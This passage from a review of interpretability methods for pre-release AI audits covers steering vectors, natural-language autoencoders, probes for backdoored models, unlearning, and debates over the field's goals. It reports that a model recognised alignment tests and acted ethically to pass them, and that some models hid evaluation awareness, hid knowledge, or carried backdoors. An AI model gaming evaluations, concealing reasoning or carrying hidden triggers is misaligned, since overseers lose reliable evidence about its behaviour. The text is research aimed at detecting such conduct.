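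Changing the prompt was a causal test, just as patching an activation is, and it took much less effort. Nanda and colleagues conclude that, in general, researchers should start with the simplest method and move to complicated ones only when it fails. The written reasoning happened to be informative in this case, but investigators will need something else when a model doesn't write down the reasons for its actions.

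### Internal evidence before a release

Developers now also use evidence from a model's internals when they assess it before release. They describe these assessments in system cards, the reports on tests and risks that accompany new models.

Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team found a direction $v$ for this awareness and subtracted a multiple of it from the activations,

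$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

The model then behaved badly about 8% of the time.

The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. It could be too low, because the vector suppressed only part of the awareness, or too high, because steering can disturb a model in other ways. The experiment did show that nobody should have trusted the 0%. This holds even if many other vectors would have had the same effect, because the auditors needed a vector that worked, not the one the model itself uses. SAEs did no better here than a simple steering vector.

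In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation into a written description. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error, roughly

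$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2.$$

The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with this tool than without it. With it, they could succeed even without the model's training data, which all the successful teams in the auditing game had.

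Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly encourage the descriptions to be faithful. The two copies could settle on a private code in which, for example, a sentence about cooking stands for suspicion. In practice, the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative as training went on, perhaps because both copies began as ordinary language models. The researchers also checked their audit findings independently, using methods such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.

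*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more critical, arguing that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description and that the verbaliser may hallucinate the thoughts an auditor is trying to monitor. These problems would be serious if the verbaliser were used to explain incidents or as an unattended detector, but they matter less when it is used to generate leads, provided that auditors check each lead the way Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

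System cards from 2026 also show why developers want this kind of evidence. Lindsey cites the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings increase the need for internal monitoring, though they don't make it more accurate.

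### Claims that something is gone

Developers sometimes need assurance about something specific, such as whether a model has hazardous knowledge. Unlearning methods train a model to forget such knowledge, and researchers usually check the result by asking the model questions on the subject. A low score could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but no longer uses it to answer.

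Shone and Dunlap studied public models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They compared the models' neurons with those of the originals to find out how each family of methods had lowered the score and whether the knowledge was still there. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where unlearning generalised well, it seemed to work like a backdoor, presumably one in which the hazardous topic triggers worse answers.

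Here internal evidence refuted an assurance that behavioural tests had seemed to support. Refuting an assurance is much easier than giving one, because a single surviving fact is enough to show that a method doesn't remove knowledge, whereas researchers who find no surviving facts may have looked in the wrong places.

Auditors who can't find a dangerous mechanism might still try to disable it without knowing where it is. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the thousands of models on Hugging Face that people have modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. Most come from individuals, and users can't easily tell whether someone added a backdoor at the same time.

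In 2024, Anthropic showed that a probe built from a few general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, could predict with high accuracy when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the same questions and steered backdoored models along it to try to switch off their backdoors. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

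A direction can therefore be good for detecting a behaviour but useless for preventing it. We would expect this if the probe detects a by-product of the backdoor rather than one of its causes, though the backdoored models also differed from Anthropic's. Harabor and colleagues add that steering can make a model's written answers worse without lowering its score on multiple-choice benchmarks. This means steering that appears to work may have side effects that the usual tests don't reveal.

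Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. The proof concerns deliberate sabotage using specially constructed models, and is no reason to think that ordinary training produces anything similar. But it does mean that no efficient method can certify every network regardless of its source, so an assurance would have to rely partly on knowing how developers trained the model and who had access to it.

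### What to aim for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most prominent case for an ambitious goal, which is that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would use it to diagnose a model's problems and then to check whether their fixes had worked.

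His reason is that models may behave well because they have learned what testers want to see, so developers need a check that doesn't depend on behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 audit illustrates this. The goal is also more modest than an assurance, since a scan that found most problems would still miss some. But "reliably" implies a known detection rate across many kinds of problem, and none of the tests described so far has measured one. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on understanding completely how networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. The team's priorities include monitoring misaligned thoughts that a model does not express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

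Neel Nanda argued against relying on interpretability alone in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He points out that current tools make errors and leave things out, and that failing to find deception does not prove there is none. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that models are too complex and messy for him to see a realistic path to the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

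Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of protection among several, because methods that rely only on behaviour also have serious weaknesses. The value of an extra layer depends on how much its misses overlap with those of the others. Suppose one monitor reads activations, another reads the model's written reasoning, and each misses 10% of dangerous cases. Together they miss 1% of these cases if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. A tool with a high error rate can therefore be worth having if it catches cases the others miss.

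The "pragmatic" approach of Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind follows from this view. Researchers choose a real safety goal, find a task on today's models that stands in for it, and measure whether a method helps with that task more than simpler methods do. The task can itself be to understand a model, as in the auditing game. Nanda and his colleagues say that full reverse-engineering still seems far away, though they don't claim it is impossible, and that highly incomplete understanding has already proved useful.

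Other critics think the field's strategy was wrong from the start. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to explaining a model from the bottom up, through its smallest parts. Models are complex systems, like weather or brains, and in such systems useful regularities tend to appear at a higher level than the individual components. A model's file is perhaps a terabyte, so a description short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out nearly all of it. They also say that years of effort have produced few practical results, and they recommend working from the top down, starting with representations of broad concepts such as honesty.

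The evidence for readable neurons weakens this case a little, because it suggests that the small parts are more intelligible than most people thought. The argument about compression still holds, because a model with millions of readable neurons is far too large for anyone to read. But working from the top down also has reliability problems, because its main tools, probes and steering vectors, have the same difficulties with unfamiliar data and rival explanations. The pragmatists use many of the same tools, so they and Hendrycks disagree more about the field's past than about what to do next.

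The pragmatic turn also has opponents. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argues that major discoveries rarely come from people who can say in advance how their work will be useful, and that a field which demands short-term results may never attempt to solve the central problem. The essay on the pragmatic "trap" adds that interpretability takes a lot of resources, so it will tend to lose to methods that need fewer when judged on immediate performance, and the work that survives will not be what produces the most understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but argue that too many already prefer to do so, and that checking their work against a measurable task every few weeks stops researchers from fooling themselves.

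In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) aim for explanations that come with a guaranteed limit on how much the omitted details could matter. They draw on renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to describe the same system at different levels of detail. A physicist can predict how water flows by averaging over the molecules, and renormalisation is a systematic way to work out which small-scale details still affect the large-scale behaviour. In a network, the details might be separate latents for Einstein and Turing, and the coarser description a single latent for scientists. They want to know when researchers can safely use the coarser description.

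A simple case shows what a guarantee would add. Suppose a dangerous action depends on a score $w\cdot h$, and an explanation leaves out a part $e$ of the activation whose length is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the omission can change the score by at most

$$|w\cdot e| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\varepsilon.$$

In 4,096 dimensions, an $e$ that points in a random direction typically changes the score by only a sixty-fourth of this amount. Tests on typical inputs would therefore understate the omission's worst-case effect by a factor of 64. The limit covers the worst case too, but a real network has many layers, and limits of this kind tend to grow at each one until they allow almost any output.

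Greenspan and colleagues offer a research agenda and do not claim that neural networks meet the strict conditions under which physicists use these methods. They would settle for diagnostics that warn when small details matter. The approach's value for safety depends largely on whether it can handle rare triggers, which have little effect on any average but can determine everything the model does next.
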